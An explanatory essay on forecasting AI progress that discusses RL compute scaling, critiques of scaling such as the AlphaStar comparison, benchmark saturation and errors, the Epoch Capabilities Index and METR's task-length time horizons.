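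When RL made up about 1% of training compute, a developer could increase RL compute tenfold and raise the total by only 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, as Ord thinks it already did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each further tenfold increase multiplies it by almost ten. He estimates that RL alone would need a million times more compute to match the gain between successive GPT generations, far more than anyone could supply.

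Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL helps largely by making longer reasoning useful, but questions the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the compute values from the charts, which contain only a few data points. Better RL algorithms can also change the slope a lot. In one comparison, a newer algorithm had more than twice the slope of a standard one, though the experiments were far smaller than o1's training. Doubling the slope in Ord's example would reduce the requirement from 10,000-fold to 100-fold.

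Epoch AI also argues that expensive reasoning soon becomes cheaper. The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability has been falling roughly 5–10× a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at around a third of the total cost. Epoch AI acknowledges that the trend may partly reflect small models that do better on benchmarks than in real use.

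This reply weakens Ord's number more than his conclusion, because even a 100-fold increase is very expensive once RL accounts for half of a large training run. Falling inference costs will make today's best results affordable to many more people and let developers buy longer reasoning at the same price, though this helps only on problems where a model can make progress by thinking for longer.

### What this does to forecasts from training compute

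A forecaster who ranked models by training compute alone would have expected GPT-5 to be worse than GPT-4.5. Using effective compute avoids that mistake, because it counts the tenfold compute saving from reasoning methods as a gain in algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows 5× a year, that saving equals about 1.4 years of growth. But a developer can make that saving only once, and it came from a change of method that past compute trends gave no reason to expect in 2024.

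The best model does not always come from the largest training run. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. Growth of 5× a year would have given a 56-fold increase over that period. A forecast that takes its starting point or growth rate from the largest runs may therefore overstate how much compute was used to train the best models.

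An AI model that fails a task with one dollar of inference may succeed with a thousand, so the date when AI can do a job depends on how much someone will pay each time. Cotra's model estimates when a developer could afford to train such an AI. A full forecast also has to estimate when users could afford to run it, and the two dates could be years apart.

None of this means that large training runs no longer matter. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training compute was growing too fast for gains that need little compute to last much more than another year. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a year later. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes it as the company's largest training project so far and its first to use more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do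 most AI computation) for pre-training. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a training time of 90 to 120 days and an estimated cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

If each chip did 10^15 useful operations a second, which is plausible for recent hardware, the run would total between 8 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, up to twice the estimate for Grok 4. Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the old trend between GPT generations. On these rough figures, OpenAI reached that scale about a year late.

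Astra's results can't show how much the extra compute contributed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" without separating their effects. The gains were also uneven across fields. Astra has the highest overall score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and set a record in mathematics, but Epoch AI's *Data Insights* places it behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

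Future pre-training may also improve models less for the same compute if good data runs short, since developers normally increase data along with model size. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, projects that a 2028 model would have about a quarter of the training data it could use, and a 2031 model about a fifteenth.

### Slow learning and the case of AlphaStar

Some critics think general AI needs something that neither more pre-training nor more RL will supply. Yarrow Bouchard argues this in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. For Bouchard, general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly from little data, so a collection of slowly learned skills doesn't amount to it, however large the collection gets.

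The main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that learned the strategy game StarCraft II. It first imitated human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years, reaching the level of the game's top players. Bouchard compares this with a deliberately generous estimate for a human. Someone who played 16 hours a day from birth and turned professional at 35 would have about 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much.

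The ratio leaves out some of what humans start with. Patel's believer points out that the genome encodes knowledge from hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a neural network starts with almost none. Each human professional also has to practise separately, but a developer can train a system once and run any number of copies. Divided among 2,600 copies, AlphaStar's training comes to about 23 years each. These points make slow learning less of a drawback, but the system still learns slowly. Some top players thought AlphaStar's win rate had levelled off because they met it repeatedly and learned to beat it. A system will lose to such players if it needs thousands of years of play to adapt and they need only an afternoon.

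Bouchard gives five reasons why more compute and data can't make up for this, the most concrete of which is a physical limit. Using Ord's calculation, Bouchard says that repeating the increase developers have already made in RL compute would take a million new data centres and five times the world's yearly electricity output, for a gain that users might not notice. Bouchard understates the gain, which Ord compares to a full GPT generation. The calculation also assumes the RL methods of 2025, and nobody knows how much RL general AI would need. David Mathers makes this point in a reply to Bouchard's post and adds that much recent progress came from better algorithms. The physical limit is a good argument against one way of scaling, but it can't support Bouchard's estimate that general AI has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving by the end of 2032.

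Another of the five reasons is vision. Bouchard argues that general AI will need to see, and that AI models can't yet learn from video the way they learn from text. Astra can operate ordinary desktop programs by looking at the screen. OpenAI reports that Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in about 40 minutes each. This shows that its vision is useful for office work, but not that a model can learn a trade by watching recordings of it. Learning from video matters more if the definition of general AI includes physical jobs, which need it far more than desk jobs do.

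Bouchard also argues that most skills produce too little data to learn from. Therapists rarely record their sessions, businesses negotiate in private, and some factory tools appear in few videos or none. RL partly reduces this problem, because a model can practise without examples as long as something can score its attempts. Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers may also overcome data shortages by training models on their own interactions with simulated and real environments. But Bouchard's argument still holds for work that is hard to score. A program can check a proof in seconds, while the effects of therapy may take months to appear and have many causes.

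A related reason is that most jobs keep changing, so a worker has to adapt from very few examples. One commenter replies that this and most of the other objections come down to the lack of continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training. Bouchard answers that a system could learn continually and still need 2,500 times as much experience as a person. This distinction between learning continually and learning from little experience is sound.

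Some newer evidence on quick adaptation comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. Bouchard dismisses nearly all benchmarks as measures of progress towards general AI but allows a possible exception for the ARC-AGI series. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. In September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing context. The games are much simpler than a job, and the gap between Astra's two scores shows how much the surrounding software matters. Still, the rise since March is a large improvement on a test of the ability that Bouchard considers missing.

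### New results in mathematics

Bouchard's last reason is that language models barely generalise beyond their training data. Bouchard wrote that the models had not produced one correct and novel idea in any scientific, technical, medical or academic field after years of use by around a billion people, and doubted that even a millionfold increase in data and compute would change this.

Mathematics has since provided the clearest test. Genewein and colleagues' list of 2026 results includes a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. It also includes a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' advantage over ordinary ones. Other entries are candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how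 hard certain problems are to compute, and a batch of several hundred manuscripts.

These results have been checked to different degrees. The proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture has a version in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a proof. This leaves little room for error in the reasoning, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis are only candidates, and the Navier–Stokes proof is a claim by OpenAI, whose model produced it. OpenAI also produced the batch of 722 manuscripts. Many have Lean proofs, but The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that the company warned the others could contain errors.

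Bouchard's claim covered every field, so a single correct new theorem would make it false. With so many machine-checked proofs, it very probably no longer holds, even if many of the other results turn out to be wrong. This happened within a year of Bouchard's post, with far less than a millionfold increase in compute.

But mathematics also suits these methods unusually well, because a system can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that passes the check. Such success shows that models can go beyond their training data, which Narayanan and Kapoor had also doubted. It is much weaker evidence about how quickly a model learns, or about fields where only a long experiment can test an idea.

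### Whether breadth can stand in for fast learning

The opposing case is that if general AI means matching people across cognitive work, a system could qualify even if it learned much more slowly than a person would. Training can cover a very wide range of skills in advance. The system then only has to learn what is new about each task, which it can do during the task by reading documents, trying things and keeping notes. This learning doesn't change the model's parameters, so the inefficiency of training doesn't directly limit it.

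An accountant who joins a new firm already knows accounting but has to learn the firm's clients, software and habits. A model trained on far more accounting than any person has seen could read the firm's records in its first hour and might need little else. Patel's believer expects larger models to get better at this kind of learning, because training on very diverse data favours general ways of handling new information. The sceptic replies that a child who learns that the Sun is at the centre of the solar system immediately sees the night sky differently, whereas a model has to meet the same idea many times during training. But that comparison only covers learning during training, and a model given Copernicus's argument in its prompt can often apply it straight away if it already knows enough to follow it.

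The disagreement is mostly about how much of a job a worker can learn from written material and short trials. Notes work well for facts and procedures but may work badly for judgement that builds up over months, such as knowing which research problems are worth pursuing or when a client is about to leave. Mathers thinks the training methods may be more general than the systems they have produced so far, since similar techniques work for language, images, Go and proteins. He still puts his median estimate for general AI about 25 years away. Bouchard expects systems that generalise poorly to fail in jobs that need this kind of judgement, however much they have read. To settle this, researchers would have to give an AI system an unfamiliar job for several months and see whether its work keeps improving as a new employee's would.

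## What a capability score can measure

Anyone who says how fast AI is improving needs a way to measure how much better one model is than another. Most graphs of AI progress plot test scores against time. The scores are harder to interpret than the dates, because ten points near the bottom of the scale may represent far more improvement than ten points near the top, or far less.

### Rankings, differences and multiples

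An ordinal scale ranks things without measuring the distances between them. Exam marks are usually an ordinal measure of ability. A student with 80 marks in chemistry probably knows more than one with 60, who probably knows more than one with 40, but the two differences in knowledge need not be equal.

An interval scale also lets us compare differences. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise as going from 20 to 30. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because zero Celsius is just the freezing point of water. To say how many times hotter one temperature is than another, we need a ratio scale, which has a true zero. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero. In kelvins the two temperatures are 293 and 283, so 20°C is about 3.5% hotter than 10°C.

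| Scale | Changes to the numbers that lose nothing | Claims it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any formula that keeps the order | "Model A is better than model B" |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding any constant | Also "progress is accelerating" |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Also "twice as capable" and "50% better each year" |

"Progress is accelerating" needs an interval scale because it compares this year's gain with last year's. If all we have is a ranking, the same history can have almost any shape. Suppose a company releases one model a year, each better than the last, and three analysts score them:

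| Year | Analyst 1 | Analyst 2 | Analyst 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 50 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 75 |
| 3 | 30 | 8 | 88 |
| 4 | 40 | 16 | 94 |
| 5 | 50 | 32 | 97 |

The first analyst's graph is a straight line, the second's is an exponential and the third's has nearly flattened out. All three give the same rankings, so the rankings alone give no reason to prefer one graph to another.

Published measures of AI progress differ in much the same way. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen in roughly straight lines, while time horizons have grown exponentially. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on the index reports that a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. The two graphs therefore show much the same progress on different vertical axes. Progress has been steady if ability is proportional to the index, and exponential if it is proportional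 to task length.

### From a score to an ability

Inferring ability from a test score takes two steps. The first is from the score to what the test measures, and the second is from that to the ability people care about. A typing test measures words per minute very well, but an employer who uses it to hire a secretary also has to assume that typing speed is related to performance in the rest of the job.

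A ranking can still be right after both inferences, even if neither is very reliable. Other things being equal, the faster typist is probably the slightly better secretary. Claims about the size of a difference are much less reliable. Someone who types 80 words a minute is twice as fast as someone who types 40, but nobody would conclude that she is twice as good a secretary.

Benchmark scores have the same weakness. A model that solves 60% of a set of mathematics problems has solved twice as many as one that solves 30%, so the percentage is a ratio scale for the number of problems solved. But that ratio depends on which problems the designers included, so it doesn't measure how much better the first model is at mathematics. On a test of 300 problems, a gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more problems solved. The new model may be better at mathematics generally, or it may have learned one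 technique that works on 60 similar problems. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* makes the general point that average accuracy reveals little about why a model succeeds or how its abilities extend beyond the test.

How much a gain matters also depends on the task. Software that lands aircraft safely 90% or even 99% of the time is useless, so almost all the value comes from the last fraction of a percent. But a system that proposes new antibiotics could become very valuable if its success rate rose from 0% to just 1%.

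Benchmarks are still useful. A higher score is usually decent evidence of a better model, and a benchmark can show that models now do something they couldn't do before. But a higher score is much weaker evidence of how large the improvement was.

### Saturated and faulty tests

Every test covers a limited range of difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives an example at each end. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. The later models o1 and o3 would both probably get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning. A test is saturated once the best models score close to the maximum. Scores then level off because few problems are left to solve, even if the models keep improving.

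According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5% of the problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, when the tier launched in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026. Astra then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated. Tier 4 can no longer distinguish Astra from a model that is much better at mathematics.

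The two percentages also come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a correction that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4, which started with 50. The errors can't explain most of the rise. Even if the same share of Tier 4 problems had errors, and every one of those errors had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, the launch score would still have been below 50%.

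Errors did more damage to SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs in software. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed, which make up 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) has rated the benchmark "Flawed" since September.

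About 82 of the audited problems have bad tests, which is 16% of the whole set. A programmer who fixed every bug correctly might therefore score as low as 84%, while a model that remembered the accepted answers could score higher. Above 84%, even the ranking of models is doubtful, because a higher score may reflect a better memory of the test.

### Elo ratings

Instead of counting correct answers, researchers can compare models with each other. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player a rating R and predicts results from the difference:

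P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

In the Elo system, a lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning. A lead of 120 points gives odds of about 2 to 1 anywhere on the scale, so a player rated 1,320 has the same advantage over one rated 1,200 as a player rated 2,720 has over one rated 2,600. Elo is therefore an interval scale. It can also be converted into a ratio scale by defining a player's strength as 10^(R/400), where R is the player's rating. A player with twice the strength of another has twice the odds against any given opponent, and a player with zero strength would lose every game.

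For games, a rating comes close to what a measure of AI capability needs, because being good at chess is close to being likely to win at chess. The scale still depends on the game. Luck narrows the gap between players, so the same difference in skill would give a smaller rating difference in backgammon than in chess.

Most work has no opponent, though. Suppose two models write programs for the same tasks and the faster program wins. If one model's programs are usually 1% faster, it might win 999 contests out of 1,000. Its odds of winning would then be 999 to 1 and its lead about 1,200 points, but that wouldn't make it 999 times better at programming. The scale correctly measures the odds of winning, which are a poor guide to how much better the work is.

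Some public leaderboards calculate Elo ratings from votes in which people choose the better of two answers. These ratings measure how likely people are to prefer one model's answer over another's, which depends on style as well as correctness.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Elo's mathematics also works when a model's opponent is a test. A model that answers half the questions correctly has even odds against the test, and one that answers 80% correctly has odds of 4 to 1. The ECI builds on this idea. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, so that analysts can compare models released too far apart for a single benchmark to cover.

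The formula comes from item response theory, a method for comparing students who sat different exams:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model two units above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model one unit below it should score 27%, so those two models are three units apart. Turned round, the formula gives capability from a score:

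capability − difficulty = ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

With a slope of 1, scores of 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% are spaced one unit apart. A gain of 23 percentage points near the middle counts as much as a gain of 7 near the top.

The slope depends on how widely a benchmark's tasks range in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with the puzzle test ARC-AGI. Their estimated difficulty is the same, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 more to do so on ARC-AGI.

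This helps interpret the jump on FrontierMath Tier 4. Ignoring the change of problem set, going from 5% to 97.6% takes about 6.65 units divided by the slope, which is 83 ECI points at a slope of 0.08 and about 17 at a slope of 0.4. In Epoch AI's later data, the best ECI score rose by only 12.5 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Tier 4 may well have a steep slope, then, because its problems are similarly difficult for AI models and many came within reach at about the same time.

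Capability, difficulty and slope are all unknown in advance, so software estimates them together by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. Results from models that have taken several tests put those tests on a common scale. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 1, and model A scores 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. The hard test must then be three units more difficult. If model B scores 50% on the easy test and model C scores 50% on the hard one, C is three units more capable than B, even though they have no test in common.

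The fit does not determine the zero or the size of the unit, so Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The ECI is therefore not a ratio scale, and the ratio of 1.15 between these scores has no meaning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, used another scale, on which the two models scored 1.81 and 2.65, a ratio of 1.46.

### How well the single number does

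The paper applied the method to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The estimates used no release dates or training compute, yet the estimated capability of the best models rose roughly linearly with time. From 2023 it rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 0.84 units apart on this scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so the yearly rise is roughly 13 ECI points.

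The resulting rankings broadly match what people find when they use the models. The estimates also track the models' time horizons, which played no part in the fit. The researchers took about 60% of the models with known time horizons, fitted a line from estimated capability to the logarithm of the horizon, and checked it on the rest. Estimated capability accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data.

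A single capability score doesn't show a model's particular strengths and weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall score predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A model with a higher overall score may therefore be the worse choice for a buyer who only wants help with code.

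The paper also tested whether developers tune models to the benchmarks they advertise. It compared recent benchmarks on which a major developer had reported results with recent ones on which none had. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, which equals about two months of progress at the latest rate and could easily be due to chance. This is fairly good evidence against large-scale gaming of particular tests, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that all the benchmarks favour the same narrow kind of skill.

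### The curve sets the intervals

Epoch AI describes its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. That would make the ECI an interval scale for capability, a much stronger claim than that it ranks models well.

The intervals come largely from the choice of curve. Under the formula above, moving from 50% to 73% on a benchmark takes as much extra capability as moving from 73% to 88%, but this follows from the formula, not from a separate measurement of capability. If scores instead rise in a straight line with capability until they reach 100%, the first step is about one and a half times as large as the second. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a straight-line version fitted about as well as the S-shaped curve, accounting for 86.8% of the variation in scores against 86.4%. We can't tell from the benchmark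 data which version has the right intervals.

This choice probably matters more for small gaps than for the long trend. Models have usually taken several tests of different difficulty, and a score in the middle of one test limits how far the curve can stretch the gap at the edge of another. But this assumes that every benchmark has a curve of the same basic shape, differing only in position and steepness.

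Without it, only the ranking is left. Let each benchmark b have its own rising curve f_b, so that score = f_b(C) for a model of capability C. Now define a new capability scale C* = 2^C. Since C is the base-2 logarithm of C*:

score = f_b(C) = f_b(log₂ C*)

Each benchmark gets a new curve, and the predicted scores don't change. If C rises by one unit a year, C* doubles every year, so the same test results fit both steady and exponential progress. Anyone who wants to choose between them has to justify the shape of the curves.

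Even if the S-shaped curve is exactly right, a point on the index would describe only the odds of answering test questions correctly, and the change in those odds would differ between tests. One extra ECI point raises the odds of success by about 8% on WeirdML and about 23% on ARC-AGI. Even a perfect scale for answering mathematics questions would not automatically measure mathematical ability, because the second inference, from test performance to ability, would still be missing.

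People's impressions don't obviously support the intervals either. The paper puts the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at about 1.0, but many users found the second jump less impressive. The paper offers two plausible explanations: OpenAI released several notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so users never saw the whole jump at once, and data on the older models are sparse. The scale may also exaggerate recent progress, and there is no independent measure of capability to check it against.

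### Benchmarks made for current models

Benchmark designers have good reason to choose tasks that the best current models mostly fail but that the next few generations might manage, because a test that every model fails, or every model passes, can't be used to compare them. The tests therefore change as models improve.

Changing the mix of benchmarks in an index can change its trend. Suppose models gain 10 points a year in mathematics and 4 points a year in everything else, and an index weights the two equally. The index rises by 7 points a year. If its designers then add enough mathematics tests that mathematics makes up three quarters of the index, it rises by 8.5 points a year. Progress appears to have sped up by about a fifth, although neither rate has changed. The ECI is not a simple average, but its meaning also depends on which benchmarks it includes, and the paper that introduced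 the method acknowledges that its selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which sometimes gives different results from Epoch AI's. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd's best guess is that Anthropic includes more programming and multi-step tasks, while gains in mathematics do more to raise scores at the top of Epoch AI's scale. A forecaster who reads a trend from either version therefore also accepts a judgement about which skills matter.

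New benchmarks may also differ in how sharply they separate models. If progress slowed while designers chose tasks from an increasingly narrow range of difficulty, raw scores could keep rising as fast as before. The estimated slopes are meant to correct for this, but the correction again assumes that all the curves have the same shape.

### Whether progress sped up in 2024

The claim that AI progress accelerated in 2024 rests heavily on these measures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a break in April 2024, with the best models gaining 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. This 1.95-fold increase fell just short of the paper's threshold of a doubling. When the researchers ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to look for other evidence.

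Later data support the break. Epoch AI puts the pace at about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after. In another analysis, it found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, while models without reasoning gained about 6.

The break comes five months before the models that supposedly caused it, probably because reasoning brought a one-off jump as well as faster growth. In Epoch AI's data, o1-mini came out in September 2024 about 4 points above the best model without reasoning from the same month. If one line rises 8 points a year faster than another and is already 4 points ahead, the two lines crossed half a year earlier, in about March 2024. A method that fits a continuous line with a single bend will put the bend near that crossing, even if nothing unusual happened then.

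The sceptical explanation is that the tests changed at the same time as the models. If the newer benchmarks concentrate on long chains of reasoning in mathematics and code, they test what reasoning models do best. The index would then rise faster partly because it was measuring something slightly different.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built only from mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML results. In the first three, separate straight lines for models with and without reasoning predicted later results best, and the reasoning line was two to three times as steep. The finding also held when the analysis used an estimate of the best available score for each day, which kept a burst of new releases from being mistaken for faster progress.

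WeirdML showed no acceleration. One possible reason, according to Epoch AI, is that the test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI also warns that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, perhaps too little to detect a change. It adds that the other three measures come mostly from programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works well.

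So the agreement between the first three measures is weaker evidence than it looks, because they cover much of the same subject matter and could share a distortion. In the original paper, refitting the index on 100 random selections of benchmarks gave a median of 0.54 units a year, almost the same as before. This shows that the trend doesn't depend on a small group of tests, but a bias common to most of the newer tests would still affect any random selection.

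Epoch AI has a better reply, which is that a smooth change of scale can turn a straight line into a curve but can't create an abrupt change in slope at a particular date. If the slope did change abruptly in 2024, then either the models or the tests changed abruptly. But the data aren't clear enough to show that this happened, because several smoothly accelerating curves fit each of the three measures nearly as well as the separate lines do.

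In early 2025 the best reasoning models scored higher than GPT-4.5, the strongest model without reasoning. This comparison depends only on the order of the scores, so it holds on any scale that keeps that order. The new training methods clearly produced better models, at least in mathematics and programming. The claim that progress in general capability nearly doubled in speed also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

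A forecaster can use the index without settling how much capability a point represents. If the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, it is reasonable to predict next year's score by extending the line, even if the points are slightly uneven in size. The prediction becomes useful if particular scores reliably correspond to particular achievements, such as finishing a certain kind of software project. Researchers can check that relationship directly, and it doesn't have to be linear.

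Measures with their own units, such as money, avoid part of the problem. Money has a true zero, so a firm that will pay $200 a month for one model and $20 for another values the first ten times as much. But that ratio measures the models' value to that firm, not their capability. A small improvement can be worth a lot if it makes a model reliable enough to use unsupervised, while a firm whose work the old model already did well can gain nothing from a large one.

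## Task length as a measure of progress

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's main figure is the 50% horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a person. Much of the appeal of this measure is that time has a true zero, so a four-hour task is twice as long as a two-hour one.

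Hours are also an attractive unit because tasks can always get longer, whereas a test score stops at 100%, and because employers already buy work by the hour. Whether a doubled horizon means that a model is twice as capable depends on how METR converts test results into hours.

### From test results to hours

METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a goal that a program can check. Time Horizon 1.1, the version it used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long rather than two and a half. When METR has no reliable human time for a task, it estimates one.

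Each model then attempts each task several times. Models do well on short tasks and badly on long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and a β of 1, a model should complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The same curve gives the 80% horizon:

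80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

This is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and about a tenth if β is 0.6.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model succeeds about half the time on tasks at its horizon, but its chance of success varies from task to task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always completed about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

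Each task also has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated program, where each fix exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

### From minutes to half a day

The first five figures below come from the table that METR (2026) published with Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026.

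| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |

The Opus 4.6 figure is not quite comparable with the others, because METR corrected a mistake in its method on 3 March 2026. The fitting software had penalised steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too flat. For the strongest models, whose 50% point lies near the end of the test's range, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which exaggerates the horizon. METR (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at METR's fastest estimated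 pace.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. A higher result mainly shows that the tasks are too easy to measure the model's limit.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, while models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement.

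### How fast the horizon doubles

The doubling time depends heavily on where the data begin. METR's January estimates, which cover models released up to November 2025, were:

| Starting point | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

Other estimates fall between the extremes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) says that growth may have sped up to one doubling every four months in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post responding to the January release, puts recent growth at about 10× a year, or one doubling about every 110 days. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of training compute.

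The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. With its previous set of 170 tasks, METR had estimated a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, compared with 131 days with the new set. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so the trend became steeper although the models were the same. The 89-day estimate is the least reliable of the three because it covers the shortest period and the fewest models.

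*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) gives some reason to trust the trend more than the individual horizon estimates. The reanalysis allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including their failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is less sensitive because an error that doubled every human time would also double every horizon, leaving the growth rate unchanged.

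The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger testers. If METR did, it would have recorded shorter times for those tasks than its other testers would have needed, and the estimates of long horizons and of growth would be too low.

### A working month

Suppose that a model had a 16-hour horizon in May 2026. METR counts a working month as 167 hours, so the distance to a month-long horizon is:

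log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings

These doublings take about 10 months at 89 days each, ending in March 2027. They take about 14 months at four months each, ending in July 2027, and about 22 months at 196 days each, ending in March 2028. When METR (2026) listed the measure's limitations in January, it gave 2030 as the date implied by the original long-run trend. Horizons have since run ahead of that trend.

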